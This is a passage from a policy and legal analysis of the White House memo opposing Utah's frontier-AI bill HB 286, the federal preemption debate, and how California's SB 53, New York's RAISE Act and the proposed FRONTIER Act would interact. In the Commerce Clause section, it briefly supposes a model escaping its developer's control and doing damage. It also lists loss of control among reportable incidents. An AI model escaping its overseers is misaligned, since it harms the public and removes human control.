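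Child safety advocates in Utah therefore had some reason to feel misled. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of abandoning a compromise with Trump voters under which it would not use its new powers against child safety rules. The piece attributed that promise to both Sacks and the order. It was right about Sacks but overstated what the order promised. The law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* was more careful, noting that the order does not exempt every state law with a child safety rationale.

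HB 286 also covered two subjects, catastrophic risk and children. Its safety plan for catastrophic risk would have been outside the exception even on the most generous reading, but the memo opposed the whole bill and did not suggest keeping the part on children.

Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) contains the closest thing to a later public explanation. When Axios asked about Utah later in February, a White House official replied that the administration "fully supports child safety" and had never told a state that it couldn't enact such protections. The reply implies that the White House objected to something else in the bill, but doesn't identify what. It is also hard to reconcile with a memo that rejected a bill containing child safety protections and left no room for amendment.

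### The case against a patchwork

The administration's main argument is that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Sacks told Hewitt that SB 53's reporting system was already burdensome and would become far worse when "multiplied by 50". Companies would have to report under different definitions to "50 different state regulators with 50 different deadlines". He said large companies could manage this, but start-ups would struggle with it.

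He also argued that because most major AI companies are based in California, its rules would become the rules for the whole country, whatever other states wanted. He told Republican governors who disliked the order that Trump was "the only elected official in America who can protect the red states" from this.

The point about start-ups hardly applies to HB 286, because the bill required safety plans and incident reports only from large frontier developers.

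The point about different deadlines and definitions is stronger. The California, New York and Utah texts share most of their wording, but even they would have differed on whether and how soon a developer must report a harmless theft of model weights. If all fifty states also required a summary of internal risks every three months, each large developer would send 200 a year. Most of these could be copies of the same document, but lawyers would still have to check every incident against fifty definitions.

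A state that copies California's law reduces this problem. The New York industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the act's alignment with California's law as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Sacks himself praised Governor Hochul for bringing the act closer to SB 53, according to Model Republic. Fiefia had also started from California's text, so by this reasoning he deserved some of the same praise.

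But if Sacks also objects to California setting policy for the country, copying makes that problem worse, because a Republican state that adopts most of California's law makes the policy harder to dislodge. He could therefore consistently prefer New York's revised act to its original one, since New York was going to have a law either way, and still not want Utah to become the third state when it might otherwise have had no law.

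### What happened to the laws already enacted

The administration responded much more mildly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act than it did to HB 286 in its memo to Utah. Sacks criticised SB 53 but did not commit to suing over it, a position summarised by a Bloomberg Government headline from the same week, *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). He told Hewitt that the administration would be "selective about picking these battles" because it wanted to win them in court.

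Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) predicted that Commerce would consider the act burdensome and in conflict with the order's goals. On 19 February, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York urged Commerce to put the RAISE Act and Colorado's law on its list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

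Commerce missed its 11 March deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced the list or the funding conditions. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) therefore appears to be mistaken in reporting, four days earlier, that Commerce had delivered a report singling out laws in California, Colorado and New York. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the list as unpublished, and credited only the Justice Department with meeting its deadline, by setting up the task force on 9 January.

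The first federal court action concerned Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms used in lending, admissions and hiring. On 24 April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law. In its statement, the department objected to laws that "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". SB 53, the RAISE Act and HB 286 do neither, so this objection could not easily apply to them.

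Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the Justice Department's statement does not mention the task force and that its complaint does not discuss effects on other states. The government's first case therefore did not include the patchwork argument. ABC News carried a report in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. The report overlooked the Colorado intervention, but it does suggest that no one had noticed a federal suit against California or New York.

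Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal still specifically mentioned Colorado's AI law, even though the state had already repealed it.

### Pressure on other Republican states

White House officials also contacted legislators in Florida, another Republican state, about opposing the AI Bill of Rights backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, Model Republic reported in February. The state Senate passed the bill in early March, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios. DeSantis later added AI to a special legislative session, according to an article published by Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers.

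Events in Tennessee and Nebraska are better evidence of what the White House wanted. Republican senators in both states had introduced bills that resembled the California and New York laws. Axios reported in April that White House officials had pressed for changes to both, and that the sponsors had narrowed the bills to cover only chatbots.

Ken Yager, the sponsor of Tennessee's bill, told a committee on 7 April that he was amending it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He added that the bill covered only chatbots and did not regulate companies merely for being frontier developers. His original bill, like Fiefia's, had combined duties for AI companies with protections for younger users.

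| Measure | Stage in early 2026 | Response from the administration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Criticism from Sacks | Still in force |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, with an agreed amendment pending | Praise from Sacks for the move towards SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB24-205 | Enacted | Criticism in the order; intervention in xAI's lawsuit | Repealed by July |
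| Utah HB 286 | Awaiting a House vote | Private talks with Fiefia, then the memo | Failed |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Passed by the Senate | Contacts with legislators | Blocked by the House speaker in March |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | In committee | Suggested amendment | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Under debate | Request for changes | Narrowed to chatbots |

### The dispute among conservatives

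Some of the sharpest criticism of the White House came from the right. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner that the White House was right to fear clumsy government interference, especially rules that turn "safety" into an excuse for policing speech. But he thought HB 286 was nothing like that, because it left technical design to the companies, created no new regulator and required powerful firms to be open about serious risks. He argued that if the bill had flaws, the White House should have proposed clearer definitions or different penalties.

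Haskins also used the argument about foreign competition to support regulation. Large AI companies often prefer one set of standards for all markets, so if American states and Congress write no rules, the companies may follow European or Chinese ones. This argument is more convincing for Europe, whose code of practice already shapes the safety plans of several American developers, than for China, where the leading American chatbots are not available.

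An article in Compact, a political magazine, called the administration's focus on "woke" Democratic states a "canard", because its new policy's first major target was Utah, a reliably Republican state. About a dozen child safety groups told Utah's legislative leaders that nothing in the bill conflicted with Republican Party priorities. Their organiser, the Child First Policy Center, also spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards in Salt Lake City telling Sacks to stay away.

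Defenders of the administration have mostly argued for its general policy rather than the memo. Hewitt, a conservative radio host who also teaches law, told Sacks that he "stood up and cheered" at the order. He argued that the Constitution gave Congress authority over interstate commerce to keep the states from spoiling it. He had worked in environmental law and remembered overlapping state rules there as a nightmare. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans added in a letter that general laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks, even in states without an AI law.

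The White House's best reply to Haskins is that a modest bill can still do harm when combined with other states' laws. Sacks described this to Hewitt as an "externality", because each governor sees the benefit of protecting his own state while the whole country bears the burden of fifty different approaches. If that is right, it doesn't matter much that HB 286 was reasonable on its own. A defender could add that the memo was gentler than a lawsuit or a funding cut, since it had no legal force and Utah's legislators were free to ignore it.

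The disagreement is largely about whether Congress will act. Waiting for a single national law makes sense if one is coming soon. Sacks said in late March that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026)). Congress did not do so, and each month without a federal law strengthened the critics' case. Governor Cox agreed with seeking American dominance in AI, but not at the expense of state safety laws (Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026)). He called it "preposterous" for Washington to tell the states to back off.

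### Opposition to any state rules for frontier developers

The best-supported reason for the memo is that the White House did not want states to regulate frontier model developers. Sacks had attacked SB 53's reporting system two months earlier, and HB 286 would have created another one. In Tennessee and Nebraska, the White House sought changes that removed this kind of rule but kept rules on chatbots. It sent no comparable memo against Fiefia's own bill on companion chatbots, which was moving through the Utah House at the same time.

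Administration officials also doubted the danger that such rules are meant to address. Sacks told Hewitt that he was "not that worried" about AI becoming a catastrophic technology, and compared chatbots to a better web search. At a summit in India the week after the memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, criticised a focus on "safety and speculative risks". If officials thought catastrophic risk was mostly speculative, they would have seen little benefit in such rules to justify even a small burden.

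This could also explain the word "unfixable". Without the rules for frontier developers, HB 286 would have become mainly a chatbot bill, and Fiefia already had one. However, Yager got a suggested amendment and Fiefia, according to an anonymous source quoted by Axios, did not. The White House may have softened its approach after the criticism in February, or after it published its own proposals for federal law in March. The Tennessee case shows what officials wanted in April, so using it to explain their position in February involves some guesswork.

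### A Republican bill that legislators could still stop

Another explanation for why the White House chose Utah and used a memo is that stopping a bill is much easier than defeating a law. A lawsuit against SB 53 would need a sound legal theory and might take years, while a memo to a friendly legislature needs no legal theory and takes little time. The White House also had few alternatives, because the Commerce list was due on 11 March, five days after Utah's session ended. Even if it had arrived on time, it could not have influenced the vote.

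The memo went to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, who had much more reason to care about the president's opinion than Democratic leaders in California and New York did. New York's legislature was also still working on its amendment to the RAISE Act in February, but blocking the amendment would have left the stricter 2025 text in place.

The pattern in other states fits this explanation well. The known cases of direct White House pressure on pending bills all involved Republican legislators. Financial pressure may have influenced Democrats, however. In Virginia, where they held the majority, legislators shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly because they feared losing federal broadband funds, according to Pluribus News. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened to withhold those funds from Utah.

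This explanation and the one about frontier developers could both be true. The White House opposed state rules, and it had an opportunity to act on that in Utah, a Republican state where the bill was still unfinished.

### A threat to the argument for federal preemption

HB 286 might also have weakened the case for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It could have done so in two ways.

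One possible explanation is that similar laws in several states look less like a patchwork, which weakens the case for preemption. In its first report on the memo, Axios suggested that California's and Utah's measures could together set a de facto national standard just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. After a third law on California's model, opponents of preemption could have argued that the states were already solving the problem. Sacks could have replied that Utah's measure differed from California's, especially on stolen weights and children.

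The other concerns party politics. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, published by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, notes that the administration defends its framework by citing "woke" laws in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. That description would have been harder to defend if Utah had adopted many of the same provisions. The state was already a problem for supporters of preemption. The Kiowa County Press reported that twelve of Utah's Republican lawmakers had signed a letter urging Congress to reject a preemption provision in a defence bill.

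Michael Toscano, who directs the Institute for Family Studies' work on technology, told Transformer that the strategy was "to make it as painful as possible for red states or Republican legislators" to pass anything. He is an informed critic, but this was his impression. No official is on record as worrying about either the number of similar laws or the party behind them. The choice of Republican targets is weak evidence of either concern, since the White House would also have chosen them because it had more influence there.

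If the White House wanted to discourage other states from passing similar laws, it had limited success. With nearly unanimous support from both parties, Illinois lawmakers later passed a bill that borrowed from California and New York and added an independent audit. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent".

### National security

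Two Republican leaders in Utah said the White House had raised a national security concern, but neither explained it. The White House may have meant the race with China. If so, the concern adds nothing to the patchwork argument, and it applies weakly to a bill that would mostly have required large companies to publish documents.

Officials could have made a more specific version of this argument, though none is known to have done so about either HB 286 or SB 53. HB 286 would have required developers to send a small state office confidential summaries about their most capable unreleased models, and a foreign intelligence service might find that office easier to hack than the developers. SB 53 has the same weakness.

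Toscano told NPR that Sacks had been inconsistent if national security was his real motive, because he had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, KUER reported. Sacks defended that position to Hewitt, saying that the chips were behind the leading edge and that selling them would keep Chinese developers dependent on American software and take revenue from Huawei. Whether or not he is right about chips, the charge of inconsistency is weak evidence of what HB 286 would have done.

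### Was the bill too strict?

HB 286 went further than SB 53 on child protection, stolen model weights, whistleblowers and repeated violations, but it imposed lighter requirements on smaller developers and did not require a yearly review of safety plans.

The parts of HB 286 that were stricter than SB 53 may have added to the White House's objections, but they explain little by themselves. The White House could have asked Fiefia to return to California's wording, but apparently did not. New York's act is also stricter than California's, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office funded by developers, yet Sacks praised the governor who negotiated it. Sacks also considered SB 53 itself burdensome, so an exact copy would probably not have satisfied him.

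### Did industry ask for the memo?

The explanation with the least evidence is that companies asked for the memo. Parts of the industry did share its aim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has compared state AI rules to the economic divisions among the states before the Constitution. A group it backs spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by the firm and OpenAI's president, claimed in an advertisement that the RAISE Act created a "chaotic patchwork". Sacks is also a technology investor.

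Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the memo proved that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way" (MacKenzie, in *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*). But the memo doesn't prove that any company asked him to. Transformer found that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about HB 286. This is plausible because they already had to comply with most of the same duties in California. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and Meta had called it a positive step.

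Transformer reported that some technology lobbyists were questioning whether Sacks was serious about reaching a workable federal law. The documented spending by AI political funds in Utah came later and went to other contests. In June, KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reported that two of these funds had put a combined $1.3 million into the state's congressional primaries. The clearest sign of industry pressure is TechNet's public opposition to the bill in January, but nothing on record connects it to the memo.

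## Which of these duties could federal law override?

Congress could override almost every duty SB 53 and the RAISE Act place on developers to publish information or report it to the state. It has not done so, and the White House cannot override these duties without Congress. HB 286 never became law, so the remaining question is which of its duties would survive if Fiefia brought the bill back.

### What can cancel a state statute

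The Constitution's supremacy clause ranks the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law, but it does not mention the president's instructions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could follow its own law despite a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to carry out an international court's judgment. The Court reasoned that neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president the power to override that law. The memo to Utah was weaker still, since it only gave an opinion on a bill.

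An executive order can have the force of law if it uses a power that Congress has delegated, but the December 2025 order mainly directs federal agencies. The White House also published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that urges Congress to adopt a federal rulebook. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out that the framework "does not change the law".

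An act of Congress can explicitly override a state law, which lawyers call express preemption. It can also override one by implication, for instance if a company can't obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so SB 53 currently has little federal law to conflict with.

A federal regulation can override state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency that power. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission lacked the authority to bar states from writing their own net neutrality rules. To override state laws with the AI reporting standard that the December order asks it to consider, the commission would have to find a statute that gives it authority over AI developers. Congress wrote the communications laws mainly for telephone companies, broadcasters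 and similar businesses.

Courts can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. According to Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook*, the Justice Department's task force could argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce or that existing federal law already overrides them. Developers could also argue that the laws force them to speak.

### The burden on interstate commerce

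The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. None of the three texts favours local companies, and California's law falls most heavily on Californian ones.

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In that case, Arizona ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in Arizona, although the company already had a packing plant just across the border in California.

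A developer could use *Pike* to challenge New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, arguing that the deadline forces it to run several reporting systems. New York could reply that a company can satisfy both states by reporting everything within 72 hours, and that a few short reports a year cost a large developer very little. Sacks's complaint about 50 regulators with 50 deadlines would be stronger if many states had passed conflicting laws. Even then, a court might leave that problem to Congress.

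*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the argument even harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court let the ban stand and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it mainly affects business elsewhere. But the justices disagreed about how to weigh the burden, and four would have allowed the producers to pursue their *Pike* claim.

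California's pork rule applied to meat sold in California, while SB 53 has no territorial limit. If a developer trains a model in Texas and uses it only there, SB 53 appears to require a summary of the risks from that internal use, even though nobody in California has bought or used the model. This duty is probably the most open to a Commerce Clause challenge. California could reply that a model that escapes its developer's control in Texas can do damage in Los Angeles, and that a court should read the law as covering only companies with a real connection to the state. New York largely avoided the problem by limiting its act to models developed, deployed or operated in New York. Utah would have been more exposed than California, since most of the internal use its bill covered would have taken place in other states.

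### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can invoke it. States have the most freedom to compel disclosure under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe costs. Under that ruling, a state can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product or service if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as the languages a model supports, should easily meet that standard.

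The safety plan is a harder case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. California said it wanted only facts about existing policies, but the judges concluded that the law probably forced companies to reveal opinions on contested subjects, and they ordered a halt to those provisions. An AI developer could object to the safety plan on the same ground, because how capable a model must be before it threatens a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Sacks, for example, has said publicly that he isn't very worried about such catastrophes.

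California's best reply is that a safety plan describes the dangers of the company's own product. Courts have long accepted health and safety warnings. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation. SB 53 also leaves developers free to choose their own thresholds and wording. This reply seems fairly strong for weapons and stolen model weights, which are not political topics in the way that hate speech is, but the outcome of a case is hard to predict.

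Incident reports are easier to defend because companies have to give only a short account of an event. Keeping the reports confidential helps less than it may seem, because in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to assessments that businesses had to prepare for the state, not for the public. The law in that case required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court thought this would make companies censor content for the state.

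That ruling is the most serious threat to a child protection plan like the one in HB 286, which would also have made companies assess and reduce risks to minors. Utah could have replied that its bill concerned what a company's own chatbot does to a child, not what other people post online, and that it covered only chatbot behaviour that would be intentional or reckless if a human did it. Utah is also outside the Ninth Circuit, so federal courts there could have disagreed with the ruling.

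### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress has a much simpler route, because it can override even a valid state law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 121 would, for three years, override all state and local laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using or deploying them, according to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

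The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, distinguishes preemption, which replaces state law with federal law, from a moratorium, which pauses state law. The draft combined the two by suspending state laws for a limited time and creating federal duties for large frontier developers.

It is unclear where the line between development and deployment would fall. SB 53's safety plan covers testing and the security of unreleased models, so much of it concerns development. A transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, so California could argue that this duty regulates deployment and is permitted. Utah would have had an even stronger argument for its child protection plan, which dealt with chatbots already in use.

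On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, led by Massachusetts Democrat Michael Moore and Ohio Republican Louis Blessing, asked Congress to reject the clause. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026) objects that states could no longer write or enforce laws on the development of any AI model. That is a fair criticism of the clause's breadth, because the federal duties offered in exchange covered only large frontier developers.

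Others disliked the draft for different reasons. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

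### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill moved in that direction. They introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte's office says the bill is meant to set a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

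- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, or related facts about a model;
- audits and other outside checks of how a developer handles those risks;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents, or other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

This bar has no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. Section 9(c) exempts laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, most rules for businesses and people who use AI, rules for state governments' own use of AI, and laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems.

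Whether SB 53 survives could depend on the word "new", which the federal bill does not define. California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new. On that reading, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would both survive if the bill became law after 1 January 2027, but the catastrophic-risk duties in a revived HB 286 would come too late to survive. Developers could answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that a ban on enforcing state laws makes most sense if it covers existing ones. The sponsors clearly intend the second reading. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But courts start with the text of a law, and a sponsor's summary is weak evidence of what the whole Congress meant. Adding a sentence to the bill before a vote could settle the question.

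### What would survive, duty by duty

The table follows the sponsors' reading, under which existing state laws count. It includes HB 286 as if Utah had enacted it.

| State duty | Found in | Likely result under section 9 | Replacement in H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | All three | Overridden | Yes, with federal minimum requirements |
| Publishing risk information at a model's release | All three | Overridden | Yes |
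| Reporting critical safety incidents | All three | Overridden | Yes, normally within 72 hours |
| Summarising risks from internal use | All three | Overridden | Yes, normally every three months |
| Avoiding false statements about catastrophic risk | All three | Disputed | Partly: release reports, and very large developers' reports on their outside assessments |
| Registering and paying fees | New York | Probably overridden | Yes |
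| Protecting whistleblowers | California and Utah | Survives | None |
| Protecting children through plans and reports | Utah | Survives | None |

It is less clear that federal law could override the duty to follow a safety plan than the duty to publish one. Following a plan is not disclosure, an audit or a report, so a state might try to keep that duty. In practice the two duties are hard to separate, because SB 53 requires companies to follow the plan it makes them publish.

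Federal law may also override the ban on false statements. A state could argue that forbidding a lie differs from requiring a disclosure, but a developer could reply that both are obligations "with respect to" disclosure. If the state lost, ordinary consumer protection law would still cover many misleading claims, because section 9(c) preserves laws that do not target AI developers. For the same reason, California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue.

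New York's registration duty mostly covers ownership and contact details, which don't fit the federal bill's description of risk disclosure. But the bill's part on outside checks mentions registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model. New York could argue that this covers only registration connected with such checks, though the office that handles registration would still have little left to do.

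Whistleblower protections should survive because the three preempted areas concern what a developer discloses or reports and who audits it, not how it treats its employees. These protections would matter more because H.R. 9925 has none. An engineer in California could no longer complain that her employer had violated SB 53's reporting rules, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also protects employees who report violations of federal law.

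Under H.R. 9925, the child provisions would be the safest part of Utah's HB 286. Section 9(c)(3) covers laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors", which describes the child protection plan, the child safety summaries and the reports of child safety incidents. It also expressly allows requirements about content that promotes self-harm. Utah could therefore pass this half of the bill, even though the White House called the bill unfixable. However, the exception doesn't protect these provisions from a First Amendment challenge, and the ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta* makes them more vulnerable in court than an ordinary incident-reporting requirement.

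A stricter kind of state law might also fall outside section 9. The ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that New York dropped from the RAISE Act was not a duty to disclose, audit or report, so the express bar would not cover it. A developer could still argue that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme, because the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that an act's preemption clause doesn't rule out implied preemption.

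### What the federal duties would add and leave out

H.R. 9925 is tougher in several respects than the laws it would displace. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control, even if no one is hurt. The theft of a model's weights would therefore be reportable, and the Hugging Face break-in probably would have been too. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety plans, which no state does.

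Large frontier developers would need an independent audit every year of whether they follow their plans. At least every six months, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No office has that power under the three state texts.

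The federal penalties would also be higher. Each violation could cost $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that failed to follow its plan for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court found one violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties, so California could still help enforce the national rules after losing its own.

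Some companies would be in a different tier under the federal bill than in the states. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a large frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would count as large under the House bill but not in any of the three states. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI would count as large in the states but not under the House bill.

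The bar on state duties covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models made with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer made a dangerous model with half that computing power, a state could not require a report on its catastrophic risks, and no federal duty would apply either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

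Section 9 could also create a gap between state and federal duties. The bill gives the section no delayed starting date, so the bar would take effect at once, while developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety plans. The new incident reporting system could take 180 days to open. If SB 53 were overridden, no enforceable duty would cover some of the most important documents during those months. Delaying the bar until the federal duties begin would close this gap.

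The Center for American Progress prefers laws such as the Clean Air Act, in which federal standards set a baseline and states have some room to go further. H.R. 9925 instead sets a ceiling in its three areas. This gives companies one set of rules, but it also prevents states from fixing a federal definition that proves too narrow, as California's injury requirement did.

### Illinois's SB 315

The clause on audits would affect Illinois most, because H.R. 9925 would override SB 315's independent audit requirement and substitute its own. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 only weeks before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal bill's yearly audit suggests that a state law can shape national rules even if Congress overrides it, though similar audit proposals had been around for some time.

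### The White House accord

The administration has meanwhile sought promises from the companies themselves. In September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments in a White House accord.

A voluntary commitment cannot override a state law, and it carries no statutory penalty of its own, unlike the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But if a developer wrote the commitment into its published safety plan and then broke it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53.

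### Prospects after the November elections

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's record from early September lists no further action. A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

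Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the next Congress to want heavier regulation but notes that a bill must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The Washington Legal Foundation concluded in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

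H.R. 9925 is an attempt at a compromise that would give Republicans a national standard and Democrats stronger duties than the states have passed. Democrats could ask for more, such as whistleblower protections or the right of states to set stricter rules. Obernolte would find it difficult to accept stricter state rules, because they would bring back the patchwork of state laws that his bill is meant to prevent.
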